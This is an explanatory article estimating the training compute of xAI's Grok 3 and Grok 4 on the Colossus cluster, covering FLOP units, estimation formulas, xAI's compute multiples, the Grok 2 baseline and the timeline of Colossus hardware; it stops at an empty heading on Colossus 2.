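# Grok 3 and Grok 4 training compute on xAI's Colossus cluster

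## Training compute and how it is measured

Grok 3 and Grok 4 are large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. xAI released them in February and July 2025 and trained both on Colossus, its computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and researchers use it as the standard measure of a training run's size. xAI never published that number for either model. Its launch announcement for the first, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), puts Grok 3 at "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". The announcement for the second, *Grok 4* (2025), describes Colossus as a cluster of 200,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once) and the new stage of training as "at pretraining scale". These announcements give ratios and a chip count, so readers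 have to estimate the number of operations themselves.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Grok is the name of its family of models and of the chatbot that runs on them, which is available on the social network X. xAI announced Grok 2 on August 13, 2024, in *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024), Grok 3 on February 19, 2025, and Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, gives Grok 3's release date as April 9, 2025 on its model page, *Grok 3*. This is probably because developers got access later than subscribers did; xAI had promised a programming interface "in the coming weeks" in its February post. The seven-week difference doesn't affect the compute, but it changes where the model falls on a chart of compute against time.

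xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. It had become a SpaceX subsidiary by early February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October Musk announced yet another name, SpaceXSI, without setting a date for the change (Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*, has the details). The models have successors too, among them Grok 4.6, the subject of SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The launch announcements for Grok 3 and Grok 4 carry the old company name.

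### Units, number formats and stages of training

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. Chips often multiply and add in a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, counts that step as two FLOP, as manufacturers do when they rate their chips. Training totals are so large that people write them in scientific notation, where 3e26 means 3 followed by 26 zeros.

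The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations it uses (FLOP), while the speed of a chip or cluster is the number it can perform per second (FLOP/s). The two units are easy to mix up because many writers call the first "FLOPs" and the second "FLOPS". A cluster's speed in FLOP/s is the same whether or not anyone is training on it.

A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, regardless of how much of its speed the work uses. An H100-hour is one GPU-hour on Nvidia's H100, or the equivalent on another chip.

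Utilization is the share of a chip's rated peak speed that goes into useful training operations. It is always well below 100%, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips over the network. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs spread over many machines.

The peak depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number (16 in BF16, 8 in FP8). An H100 has a rated peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s in BF16 and about twice that in FP8. FP8 operations are less precise, but Epoch AI counts a FLOP the same in any format. Moving a training run from BF16 to FP8 therefore about doubles its counted compute if the chips, hours and utilization stay the same. Neither of xAI's launch posts names the format.

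In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. Training compute here means the compute used in both stages. Some published figures don't follow this convention. Epoch AI's database, for example, has a separate column for fine-tuning, the general term for further training of an existing model. Two figures may therefore not be comparable if only one includes the later stages.

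### Counting from the chips

The first way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Epoch AI works this through for ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI stated that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, a V100 being an older Nvidia chip. That takes care of both the chips and the time, because 2,500 chips for one day and 100 chips for 25 days come to the same thing. OpenAI did not state the number format. Epoch AI assumed FP16, another 16-bit format, in which a V100 has a peak of 125e12 FLOP/s. It also assumed a utilization of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

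2,500 × 125e12 × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1e21 FLOP

At 50% utilization the estimate would be 1.35e22, about 1.7 times as much. The formula multiplies its factors together, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. If a run lasted twice as long as the estimator assumed, it used twice as much compute.

An H100 running in BF16 at 40% utilization performs 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3,600 s, or 1.44e18 FLOP, in an hour. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would complete ImageGPT's training in under four minutes.

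When a company has not described its training run, the input missing from this method is mostly the time. Outsiders can often find out how many chips a data center holds, but they rarely know how many of those chips worked on a particular model or for how many days. Grok 3's launch date does not mark the end of its run, because xAI's launch post describes the model as still in training.

### Counting from the model

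The second way ignores the hardware and counts the work that the model itself requires:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The forward pass, which processes a token, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens are counted each time.

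The formula's result is approximate. For example, *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, describes a model with 213 million parameters, trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5e9 tokens in all. The formula gives 6 × 2.13e8 × 7.5e9, or about 9.6e18 FLOP. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0e18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers, which the model looks up rather than multiplies. Without them, the formula gives 6.8e18. In very large models, these tables usually hold a much smaller share of the parameters, so the formula is more accurate.

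Epoch AI prefers this method when the information is available, because it doesn't require guessing utilization. That information was not public when Grok 3 and Grok 4 launched. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that xAI had not disclosed the model's parameter count or training data. xAI's announcement of Grok 4 also gives no size or token count.

At an investment conference in November 2025, Musk said the coming Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* described this as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for each. An earlier DeepLearning.AI item, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, lists Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion. The 3 trillion figure is the better one to use because Musk is closer to the facts, but it is uncertain because it comes from a remark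 to investors, not a technical specification. A reference page from mid-2026, systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, still lists the sizes of both models as not officially disclosed.

Even a firm total parameter count would not be enough to estimate Grok 4's training compute. The same DeepLearning.AI item describes Grok 4 as a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of the network are split into blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. The formula uses the active parameters, those that help process a given token, and these can be a small fraction of the total. In Grok-1, whose design xAI published, each token used two of eight experts. If a quarter of 3 trillion parameters were active, the formula would use 750 billion. If a twentieth were active, it would use 150 billion, and the compute estimate would fall by a factor of five. Nobody outside xAI knows which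 is closer, and xAI has not disclosed the token count, which the formula also needs.

Published weights, the files that hold a model's parameters, would show the model's size, as they did for Grok 2, which has 269.5 billion parameters according to its download page, xAI's *Grok 2*. When xAI released Grok 2's weights in August 2025, Musk said that Grok 3's would follow in about six months, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported. Epoch AI's page still lists Grok 3 as a closed-weights model. Even if xAI released the weights, they would supply only one of the formula's two inputs, because the number of training tokens can't be determined from them.

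Epoch AI also describes a fallback for models with almost no published details. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the compute that would match the unknown model's score. Although xAI has published many benchmark scores, the chips used for training are a better starting point for estimating the compute of Grok 3 and Grok 4. The benchmark method works best among models with similar data and training, and heavy reinforcement learning can raise scores on mathematics and coding tests in ways that would make a curve fitted to older models overestimate the size of the pretraining run.

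Epoch AI gives its training compute estimates one of three labels, each based on a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate is "Confident" if only the utilization has to be guessed, and typically "Speculative" if it relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time. Epoch AI labels its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 "Speculative".

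### Hours, operations and dollars

Whether one training run was larger than another depends on the measure used. For example, two hypothetical runs might both use BF16 at 40% utilization, one on an older chip that has a peak of 3e14 FLOP/s and rents for $1 an hour, and the other on H100s that rent for $2 an hour.

| | Older chip | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 10 million | 6 million |
| Training compute | 4.3e24 FLOP | 8.6e24 FLOP |
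| Cost | $10 million | $12 million |

The run on the older chip used two thirds more GPU-hours than the other run but performed half as many operations. Their costs are close. If the older chip rented for $1.50 an hour, its run would cost $15 million and be the more expensive one, even though it performed the same number of operations as before. Even on identical hardware, the number of operations per GPU-hour depends on utilization. Six million H100-hours come to 6.5e24 FLOP at 30% utilization and 1.1e25 at 50%.

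A phrase like "10x the compute" has no unit. If xAI's engineers meant chip-hours, the ratio in FLOP could be higher or lower than ten, depending on the chips, number format and utilization on each side of the comparison.

An estimate for the two Groks therefore goes in this order:

1. Read xAI's claims closely enough to know what each ratio compares, and with which earlier model.
2. Count the chips that were running in Colossus at each date, as opposed to those that xAI had ordered or announced.
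3. Put the chips, a training time and a utilization into the hardware formula to get Grok 3's compute, and see whether the result fits the claimed ratio.
4. Add reinforcement learning, which for Grok 4 may be as large as pretraining.
5. Compare the totals with the trend that Epoch AI found in 2024, when the compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year.

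## What xAI said about Grok 3, and the Grok 2 baseline

Between September 2024 and February 2025, Musk or xAI four times described Grok 3's training compute as a multiple of an earlier model's. None of the statements includes a unit. Three use Grok 2 as the baseline, so converting those three into FLOP requires an estimate of Grok 2's training compute.

| Date | Speaker | Multiple | Baseline | Part of training |
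|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 21, 2024 | Musk, on X | "10X, soon 20X" | Grok 2 | A run still under way |
| Early January 2025 | Musk, on X | "10X more compute" | Grok 2 | Pretraining |
| February 17, 2025 | xAI team, launch livestream | 10 to 15 times | Grok 2 | Not specified |
| February 19, 2025 | xAI, launch post | "10x the compute" | "previous state-of-the-art models" | Not specified |

### The four multiples

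LatestLY's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 3 AI Plans* (2024) reported that Musk made the September statement in a reply to another user. Grok 3 was still training, so Musk was probably comparing the speed of two clusters, not the total compute of two finished runs. Earlier that month, Musk had announced that Colossus was online with 100,000 H100s and would double to 200,000 chips "in a few months", according to Fortune (2024). Doubling the chips would turn 10X into 20X. If that is what Musk meant, Grok 2's hardware was equivalent to about 10,000 H100s.

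The January post is the most useful of the four. "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2," Musk wrote, as quoted in Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Musk specifies the baseline and the stage of training, and he describes a finished run, but he doesn't give a unit for compute. Shilov's headline adds that the pretraining ran on 100,000 H100s, a number that Shilov inferred from the timing and that doesn't appear in Musk's post.

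At the launch livestream on February 17, xAI researchers put Grok 3's compute at 10 to 15 times Grok 2's, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a viewer's notes on the event by kasperjunge, gives the same range. The upper end seems to have come from Musk. *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Musk put the real value closer to 15, but it applies both numbers to the power of xAI's supercomputers, not to the training run.

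The launch post of February 19 uses a different baseline, "previous state-of-the-art models", which xAI did not name. The post's benchmark table compares Grok 3 with Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these are reasonable candidates. In its list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 3.8e25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6e25. Ten times those figures would be 3.8e26 and 3.6e26. Both estimates come from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute.

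Using DeepSeek-V3 as the comparison model would give a far lower result. Buntz lists it at 2.8 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At the H100's rate of 1.44e18 FLOP an hour (BF16, 40% utilization), that comes to about 4e24 FLOP. Ten times as much would be 4e25 FLOP, barely more than Grok 2 used. The launch post is therefore a poor basis for an estimate, because the result changes by a factor of nine depending on which rival the reader picks.

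Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) reported that Musk also called Grok 3 "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2" at the livestream. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this claim is easy to confuse with the compute ratio. However, capability has no agreed unit, and ten times the compute doesn't produce ten times the score on any particular test. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's xAI Claims Its New Grok 3 AI Is Better* also blurred the claim by referring to "more than 10 times the computational power of Grok 2". Computational power is a property of a computer, and the compute used to train a model doesn't determine how much it needs to run.

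### The 200 million GPU-hours

Several outlets reported a more specific number at the launch, 200 million GPU-hours. Neowin's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok 3 reasoning model* says that more than 100,000 H100s provided those GPU-hours, ten times what Grok 2 used. The American Bazaar printed the same figures in nearly the same words. Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours* attributes the number to xAI but links to no statement, while Buntz wrote only that Grok 3 "reportedly" used that much.

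The figure has no known first-hand source. It is not in xAI's launch post, SiliconANGLE's report on the livestream, or Business Today's long retelling of the event, *The Birth of Grok-3*. The four reports of the number use similar wording, which suggests that the outlets copied from one another or from a common source, so together they are probably no stronger evidence than a single report.

It is at least a plausible number. Spread over 100,000 chips, 200 million GPU-hours is 2,000 hours each, or 83 days, which fits between the start of September and early January. Converting it into FLOP requires a utilization, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B offers a real example from the same kind of chip. Buntz gives that model's training time as roughly 31 million H100-hours, and Epoch AI calculated its compute from its parameters and tokens as 3.8e25 FLOP:

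3.8e25 FLOP ÷ 31 million H100-hours = 1.2e18 FLOP per H100-hour

That is 34% utilization in BF16. At that rate, 200 million hours would come to 2.5e26 FLOP, compared with 2.9e26 at 40% utilization.

Both results are close to ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2, but this only weakly confirms the figure of 200 million GPU-hours. A writer could have produced that figure by multiplying 100,000 GPUs by a guess of 2,000 hours, or by working backwards from Musk's "10X". In either case, it adds no independent evidence. An estimator can use it to check a result but shouldn't treat it as a disclosure by xAI.

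### How 100,000 GPUs became 200,000

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025) reported that Grok 3 was trained on 100,000 H100s. Other launch coverage doubled the number. Buntz's headline credited Grok 3's performance partly to "a 200,000-GPU supercluster", and VentureBeat wrote that xAI had doubled its cluster to 200,000 chips for training. Kowatek's *Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, releases its latest flagship model, Grok 3* said xAI had been training the model in a data center "containing around 200,000 GPUs". All of these may accurately describe the data center in February 2025, but it would be an error to apply the cluster's size on launch day to the months when pretraining took place.

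xAI's own statements rule out 200,000 GPUs for most of that time. In a funding announcement on December 23, 2024, xAI wrote that Grok 3 "is currently training". The same announcement, which TelecomTalk's *xAI Raises USD 6 Billion in Series C Funding* quotes, puts the expansion in the future: "Soon, xAI will double the size of Colossus". Pretraining ended early in January, so the extra chips could have joined it for about two weeks at most. Even if all 100,000 of them had started work the next day, they would have contributed some 34 million GPU-hours, a sixth of the reported 200 million.

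The launch post also suggests that xAI pretrained Grok 3 on 100,000 GPUs. xAI wrote that it was "preparing to train even larger models on our 200,000 GPU cluster", which implies that the full cluster was for later models. But the post also describes Grok 3 as still in training and mentions "our expanded Colossus supercluster" in connection with its reasoning, so xAI may have used some of the new chips for reinforcement learning after January. For pretraining, 100,000 is still the right number. Using 200,000 with the same running time would double the estimate.

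### What is known about Grok 2

Reports differ on how much hardware xAI used to train Grok 2. In April 2024, Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that training Grok 2 took about 20,000 H100s and that Grok 3 would need 100,000, according to Data Center Dynamics. *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (The Decoder, 2024) puts the Grok 2 number at 24,000, rented from Oracle, while Fortune puts it at around 15,000.

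The lowest numbers come from the Grok 3 livestream. In Business Today's account, an xAI engineer recalls that the team could barely get 8,000 chips running at once because of cooling and power problems, and Musk adds that it was more like 6,500 effective GPUs. The account is dramatized, and its quotations may not be exact. Still, these numbers may be the best guide to the run itself, because the speakers were looking back on a finished project and describing the chips that worked together. The higher numbers may include chips that xAI had rented or expected to use.

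Epoch AI estimates Grok 2's training compute at 3.0e25 FLOP and labels the estimate "High-precision". It based the number on training time, available hardware, and statements from xAI and Musk, with the details in a separate document. Working backwards gives a sense of what the estimate requires. At 1.44e18 FLOP per H100-hour, 3.0e25 FLOP takes about 21 million H100-hours, and the length of the run then depends on the number of chips:

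| H100s in use | Days needed for 3.0e25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 24,000 | 36 |
| 20,000 | 43 |
| 15,000 | 58 |
| 8,000 | 109 |
| 6,500 | 134 |

All of these are possible. xAI announced Grok 2 on August 13, 2024, so a 134-day run would have had to begin by April 1, which is tight but feasible. The Decoder reported that Musk had originally scheduled the model for May, and a shortage of working chips would help explain the delay.

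At the livestream, xAI showed a chart that put Grok 2's compute slightly above GPT-4's, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1e25. That comparison gives some support to 3.0e25, which is a sensible central estimate for Grok 2. However, "High-precision" seems generous when the chip count is this uncertain. The total would be 1.7e25 if xAI used 8,000 H100s for 60 days, and 6.9e25 if it used 20,000 for 100 days.

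### From Grok 2 to Grok 3

Multiplying Epoch AI's baseline by the two ends of the livestream's range gives:

10 × 3.0e25 = 3.0e26 FLOP

15 × 3.0e25 = 4.5e26 FLOP

The higher result is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 for Grok 3. Epoch AI drew on xAI's and Musk's statements for both models, so the match is not independent confirmation.

If Epoch AI's baseline is off by a factor of two in either direction, so is the result:

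| Grok 2 (FLOP) | Grok 3 at 10 times | Grok 3 at 15 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5e25 | 1.5e26 | 2.3e26 |
| 3.0e25 | 3.0e26 | 4.5e26 |
| 6.0e25 | 6.0e26 | 9.0e26 |

The estimates in the table range from 1.5e26 to 9.0e26, a factor of six. Most of that spread comes from the Grok 2 baseline, since the choice between a multiple of 10 and 15 contributes a factor of only 1.5. A better estimate of Grok 2's compute would therefore narrow the range more than a transcript that settled which multiple the team meant.

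The multiple of 10 is better supported than 15 as a ratio of pretraining compute, because Musk gave it for a specific, completed stage. The 15 may be a ratio of chips, since 100,000 divided by 6,500 effective GPUs is 15.4. It could also include reinforcement learning done after January, but going from 3.0e26 to 4.5e26 FLOP takes about 100 million H100-hours. That is 100,000 H100s running continuously for 43 days, and the livestream came only about six weeks after Musk's post. xAI described Grok 3's reinforcement learning as being "at an unprecedented scale", but the company would probably have advertised it if that stage had used half as much compute as pretraining.

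A developer's compute multiple can conflict with its direct figures, as happened with Inflection AI. Inflection reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which works out to 8.4e24 FLOP using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had already reported 1e25 FLOP for the older and weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much compute as its predecessor and entered 1e25 for both. Either the GPT-4 estimate was too low or Inflection had a different number in mind for GPT-4, and it's impossible to tell which from the percentage alone.

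### Checking a company's multiple

The same problems come up whenever a developer describes a training run as some number of times larger than another. Four questions catch most of them:

1. Which model is the baseline? A named model with a known or well-estimated compute is best. "Previous models" or "the state of the art" can mean almost anything. It also helps to see whether the company reuses the baseline: xAI later claimed 100 times Grok 2's training for Grok 4, so an error in the Grok 2 estimate would affect both models.

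2. Which stage of training does the multiple cover? A company may compare the new model's pretraining and reinforcement learning together with the old model's pretraining alone. The ratio would then be higher than the growth in pretraining.

3. What is the unit? Ten times the chips is ten times the GPU-hours only if the two runs last equally long, and ten times the GPU-hours can be twenty times the FLOP if the old run used BF16 and the new one FP8.

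4. Is the figure raw or adjusted for efficiency? Some people count "effective compute", which gives credit for better training methods. If a developer performs five times as many operations and its new methods get the same result from half the work, it can claim ten times the effective compute. Only the factor of five belongs in a FLOP estimate. None of xAI's statements about Grok 3 mentions such an adjustment, so the natural reading is raw compute.

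## Which Colossus chips were available, and when

Colossus grew while xAI was training Grok 3 and Grok 4, so an estimate of training compute has to use the number of chips that were working during each run. A chip can be on order, installed, connected to power or running a training job. Companies often don't distinguish between these stages in their announcements, and outsiders can check only some of them.

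### The build, date by date

| Date | Chips | Stage | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2024 | First part of the cluster | Start of training announced | 8 MW of grid power |
| August 11, 2024 | 25,000 H100s | Installed and powered | Epoch AI's estimate |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 H100s | Announced as online | None until October |
| October 28, 2024 | 100,000 H100s | In use for training | Supplier's statement |
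| February 17, 2025 | 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s | Online, with jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs | Aerial photograph of turbines (March), utility's statement (May) |
| July 22, 2025 | The same, plus 30,000 GB200s | Announced as operational | A customer's GPU count (May 2026) |

xAI built the cluster in a former Electrolux factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024. Musk gave the building time as 122 days. Counting back from the post of September 2 leads to May 3, so the two accounts roughly agree.

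Training began before the cluster was complete. According to NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, training started 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. Musk announced the start on X on July 22 and described a cluster of 100,000 H100s, but that was the planned size. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster had 25,000 H100s drawing 35 MW on August 11.

Electricity was the main constraint. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reproduces a map that the local utility, MLGW, published in July 2024. The map shows an 8 MW substation next to the site and a "future" 150 MW one. Epoch AI puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at 139 MW, or 1.39 kW each, so 8 MW could run fewer than 6,000 of them.

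The larger substation came too late for Grok 3's pretraining. Epoch AI describes it as "almost connected" in March 2025, and MLGW reported in May that the site was receiving 150 MW. So in autumn 2024, most of the power for a full cluster must have come from on-site gas turbines. An aerial photograph from March 31, 2025 shows 35 turbines, although xAI's temporary permits were for 15. It was taken almost three months after pretraining ended, so it can't show how many chips had power in September 2024.

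The best evidence for 100,000 working chips is NVIDIA's statement of October 28, 2024, which describes a system of 100,000 Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) that xAI was using to train Grok. NVIDIA was not a neutral source, since it had helped build the cluster and wanted to sell more like it. The statement also reports "95% data throughput" for the network, which refers to traffic between the chips, not chip utilization.

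xAI says that doubling the cluster to 200,000 GPUs took another 92 days. Those days can't have followed directly after September 2, because they would have ended on December 3, and xAI still described the doubling as a future event on December 23. NVIDIA wrote in October that the expansion was already under way. If the 92 days had begun by then, they ended by January 28, 2025. Epoch AI uses February 17, when Musk put the cluster at 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s and xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". This is good evidence that very large jobs ran on the expanded cluster, though a job can be a short test.

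Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about 167,000 Colossus chips were online at the end of 2024, with a range of 139,000 to 195,000. Epoch AI got this number by interpolating between September and February. It doesn't say whether the new chips had been added to Grok 3's training run.

The last addition was 30,000 GB200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI dates them to July 22, 2025, thirteen days after Grok 4's launch. Some were probably running earlier, but xAI referred to a 200,000-GPU cluster in its launch announcement, so an estimate for Grok 4 should exclude the GB200s unless there is better evidence.

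Satellite images can't show exactly how many chips Colossus has, because the chips are indoors. Analysts instead count the cooling units outside and calculate how much heat they could remove. The Federation of American Scientists estimates 200 to 500 MW for Colossus this way. At 1.39 kW per chip, and ignoring the power used for cooling, that would be enough for 144,000 to 360,000 H100s. The federation's study isn't a fully independent check on Epoch AI's timeline, since its author also worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis.

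Epoch AI cut its estimate for Colossus by about a quarter in September 2025, when images showed that xAI had removed some of the cooling units and hadn't yet connected a third substation. Epoch AI restored the full estimate in November.

When Anthropic agreed to rent the site in May 2026, it put the capacity at more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 MW. That GPU count is a better check on the 2025 mix, and it is close to the mix's 230,000 chips.

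### H100-equivalents

Adding up different chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI divides each chip's rated peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. An H200 counts as 1.00 H100-equivalents and a GB200 as 2.53. The 2025 mix then comes to:

150,000 × 1.00 + 50,000 × 1.00 + 30,000 × 2.53 = 275,900

This is where the 276,000 figure often given for Colossus comes from. The GB200s are 13% of the chips but provide 28% of the arithmetic speed.

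The H200 counts the same as an H100 because Nvidia built it around the same processor. It differs in its memory, which holds 141 GB instead of 80 GB and moves data about 40% faster. This can reduce the time the chip spends waiting, especially when a model is generating text, so the benefit belongs in the utilization estimate rather than the peak speed.

Musk had written that Colossus would grow to "200k (50k H200s)", and the February 2025 breakdown shows that this meant 200,000 physical chips. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, called the H200 "roughly twice as powerful" and wrote that 50,000 of them would double the cluster's capacity, which gives 200,000 H100-equivalents (100,000 + 2 × 50,000). Applying the same factor of two to the February 2025 breakdown gives 250,000.

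The conversion depends on the number format because new chip generations don't speed up every format equally. For the chips in Colossus, 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic give the same answer. Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset rates a GB200 at about 2.5e15 operations per second in 16-bit formats and 5e15 in 8-bit ones, both about 2.5 times an H100. In 4-bit arithmetic, a GB200 would count as about five H100s, because Blackwell chips double their speed again while Hopper chips have no 4-bit mode.

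A more common error is to mix number formats. Dividing the GB200's 8-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed also gives a ratio of five, which would count 30,000 GB200s as 150,000 H100-equivalents instead of 76,000. The 276,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus have a combined peak of 5.46e20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and half that in 16-bit.

H100-equivalents also allow comparisons between sites that use different makers' chips. By this measure, Epoch AI ranks Colossus as the world's largest AI data center from September 2024 until June 2025, when an Amazon campus in Indiana reached 300,000 H100-equivalents.

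### The ceiling for Grok 3's pretraining

The inventory sets an upper limit on the GPU-hours available for Grok 3's pretraining. From September 2, 2024 to January 2, 2025 is 122 days:

100,000 GPUs × 122 days × 24 hours = 293 million GPU-hours

The reported 200 million GPU-hours would be 68% of this, so the number fits. The ceiling moves if the start date or the number of chips was different:

| Change | Effect (million GPU-hours) | New ceiling (million) |
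|---|---|---|
| Start on August 11 with 25,000 chips | +13 | 306 |
| Start on July 22 with 25,000 chips | +25 | 318 |
| Another 100,000 chips for the last two weeks | +34 | 326 |
| Second 100,000 chips arriving evenly from September 2 to February 17 | +106 | 399 |
| Only half the chips powered until October 1 | −35 | 258 |
| Start on September 21 | −46 | 247 |

Starting early on a partial cluster adds little, because 25,000 chips need four days to do what the full 100,000 do in one. The largest increase comes from assuming that the second 100,000 chips arrived steadily and joined the run immediately. The cluster would then have had more than 130,000 chips by late October, when NVIDIA still described it as a 100,000-GPU system, so a ceiling near 400 million is very unlikely.

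September 21 is a reasonable latest start date, since Musk said that day that Grok 3 was already in training. Starting then would still leave enough time for 200 million GPU-hours, which take 83 days on 100,000 chips. There would be too little time only if pretraining on 100,000 chips began after October 11.

### Why one run doesn't get the whole cluster

A ceiling is what the cluster could deliver if every chip worked on one model around the clock, which never happens. Epoch AI notes that AI data centers typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The 68% implied by the reported GPU-hours falls within that range. The comparison is loose because a chip can draw full power while working on something other than the main run.

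Hardware failures reduce the time a cluster spends training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or one about every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one every half hour. After a failure, the job usually has to restart from its last saved state, and engineers keep spare machines ready to replace broken ones. Meta still kept its run going more than 90% of the time, so failures alone needn't take away much training time. xAI hasn't published comparable data for Colossus.

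Experiments also use chips, since researchers test data mixtures and training settings on smaller models before and during the main run. A training run can therefore use far fewer chips than the cluster contains. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but Epoch AI points out that the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. If xAI had divided its cluster the same way, Grok 3's pretraining would have had 94 million GPU-hours, less than half the reported number. Musk's statements about the size of Grok 3's run make such a small share unlikely.

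xAI also had to serve Grok to its users. It didn't need Colossus for all of this in 2024, because it was renting chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates this outside capacity at 20,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. By mid-2025, the chatbot had a stronger model to run and xAI was selling access to developers, so the share of Colossus available for training Grok 4 is harder to guess.

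Mixed chip types didn't affect Grok 3's pretraining if it ran only on the original H100s, but they matter for later runs. In training, all the chips usually wait for the slowest to finish a step before starting the next. If xAI had split the work equally among all 230,000 chips in the 2025 mix, each GB200 would have advanced at the pace of an H100, and the cluster would have performed like 230,000 H100s, not 276,000. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, which complicates the run, or put them on a separate job, which leaves the run with only part of the cluster.

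### The rental to Anthropic

A June 2026 Bloomberg report, *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), raised doubts about how well Colossus had worked. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three data center campuses. Delays on the links between the original Colossus, now called Colossus 1, and two sites more than 10 miles away hindered that plan, and an aging network made the delays worse. They said the mix of chip generations also caused problems. SpaceX decided to rent out Colossus 1 and keep its newer sites for its own models. The company didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

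Some headlines went further than the reporting. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on Colossus 1, but Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, published a month earlier, said that the cluster "couldn't be used to train Grok". The links between campuses didn't affect either model, because the second campus, according to Epoch AI, had no working capacity until October 2025, three months after Grok 4 came out.

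The Bloomberg report's comments on the network and the chip mix are more relevant to 2025, but they don't include a utilization figure or a date when the trouble began. The GB200s arrived too late to have slowed Grok 3. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025) still described Colossus 1 as the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster", apart from Google's. The Bloomberg report is a reason not to assume unusually high utilization for Grok 4, but it doesn't justify lowering the chip count.

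Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month pays for about 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites, according to Fortune (2026). Colossus 1 has about 230,000 GPUs, so the rest must be elsewhere. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) instead gives the $1.25 billion as the price of Colossus 1.

### Colossus 2

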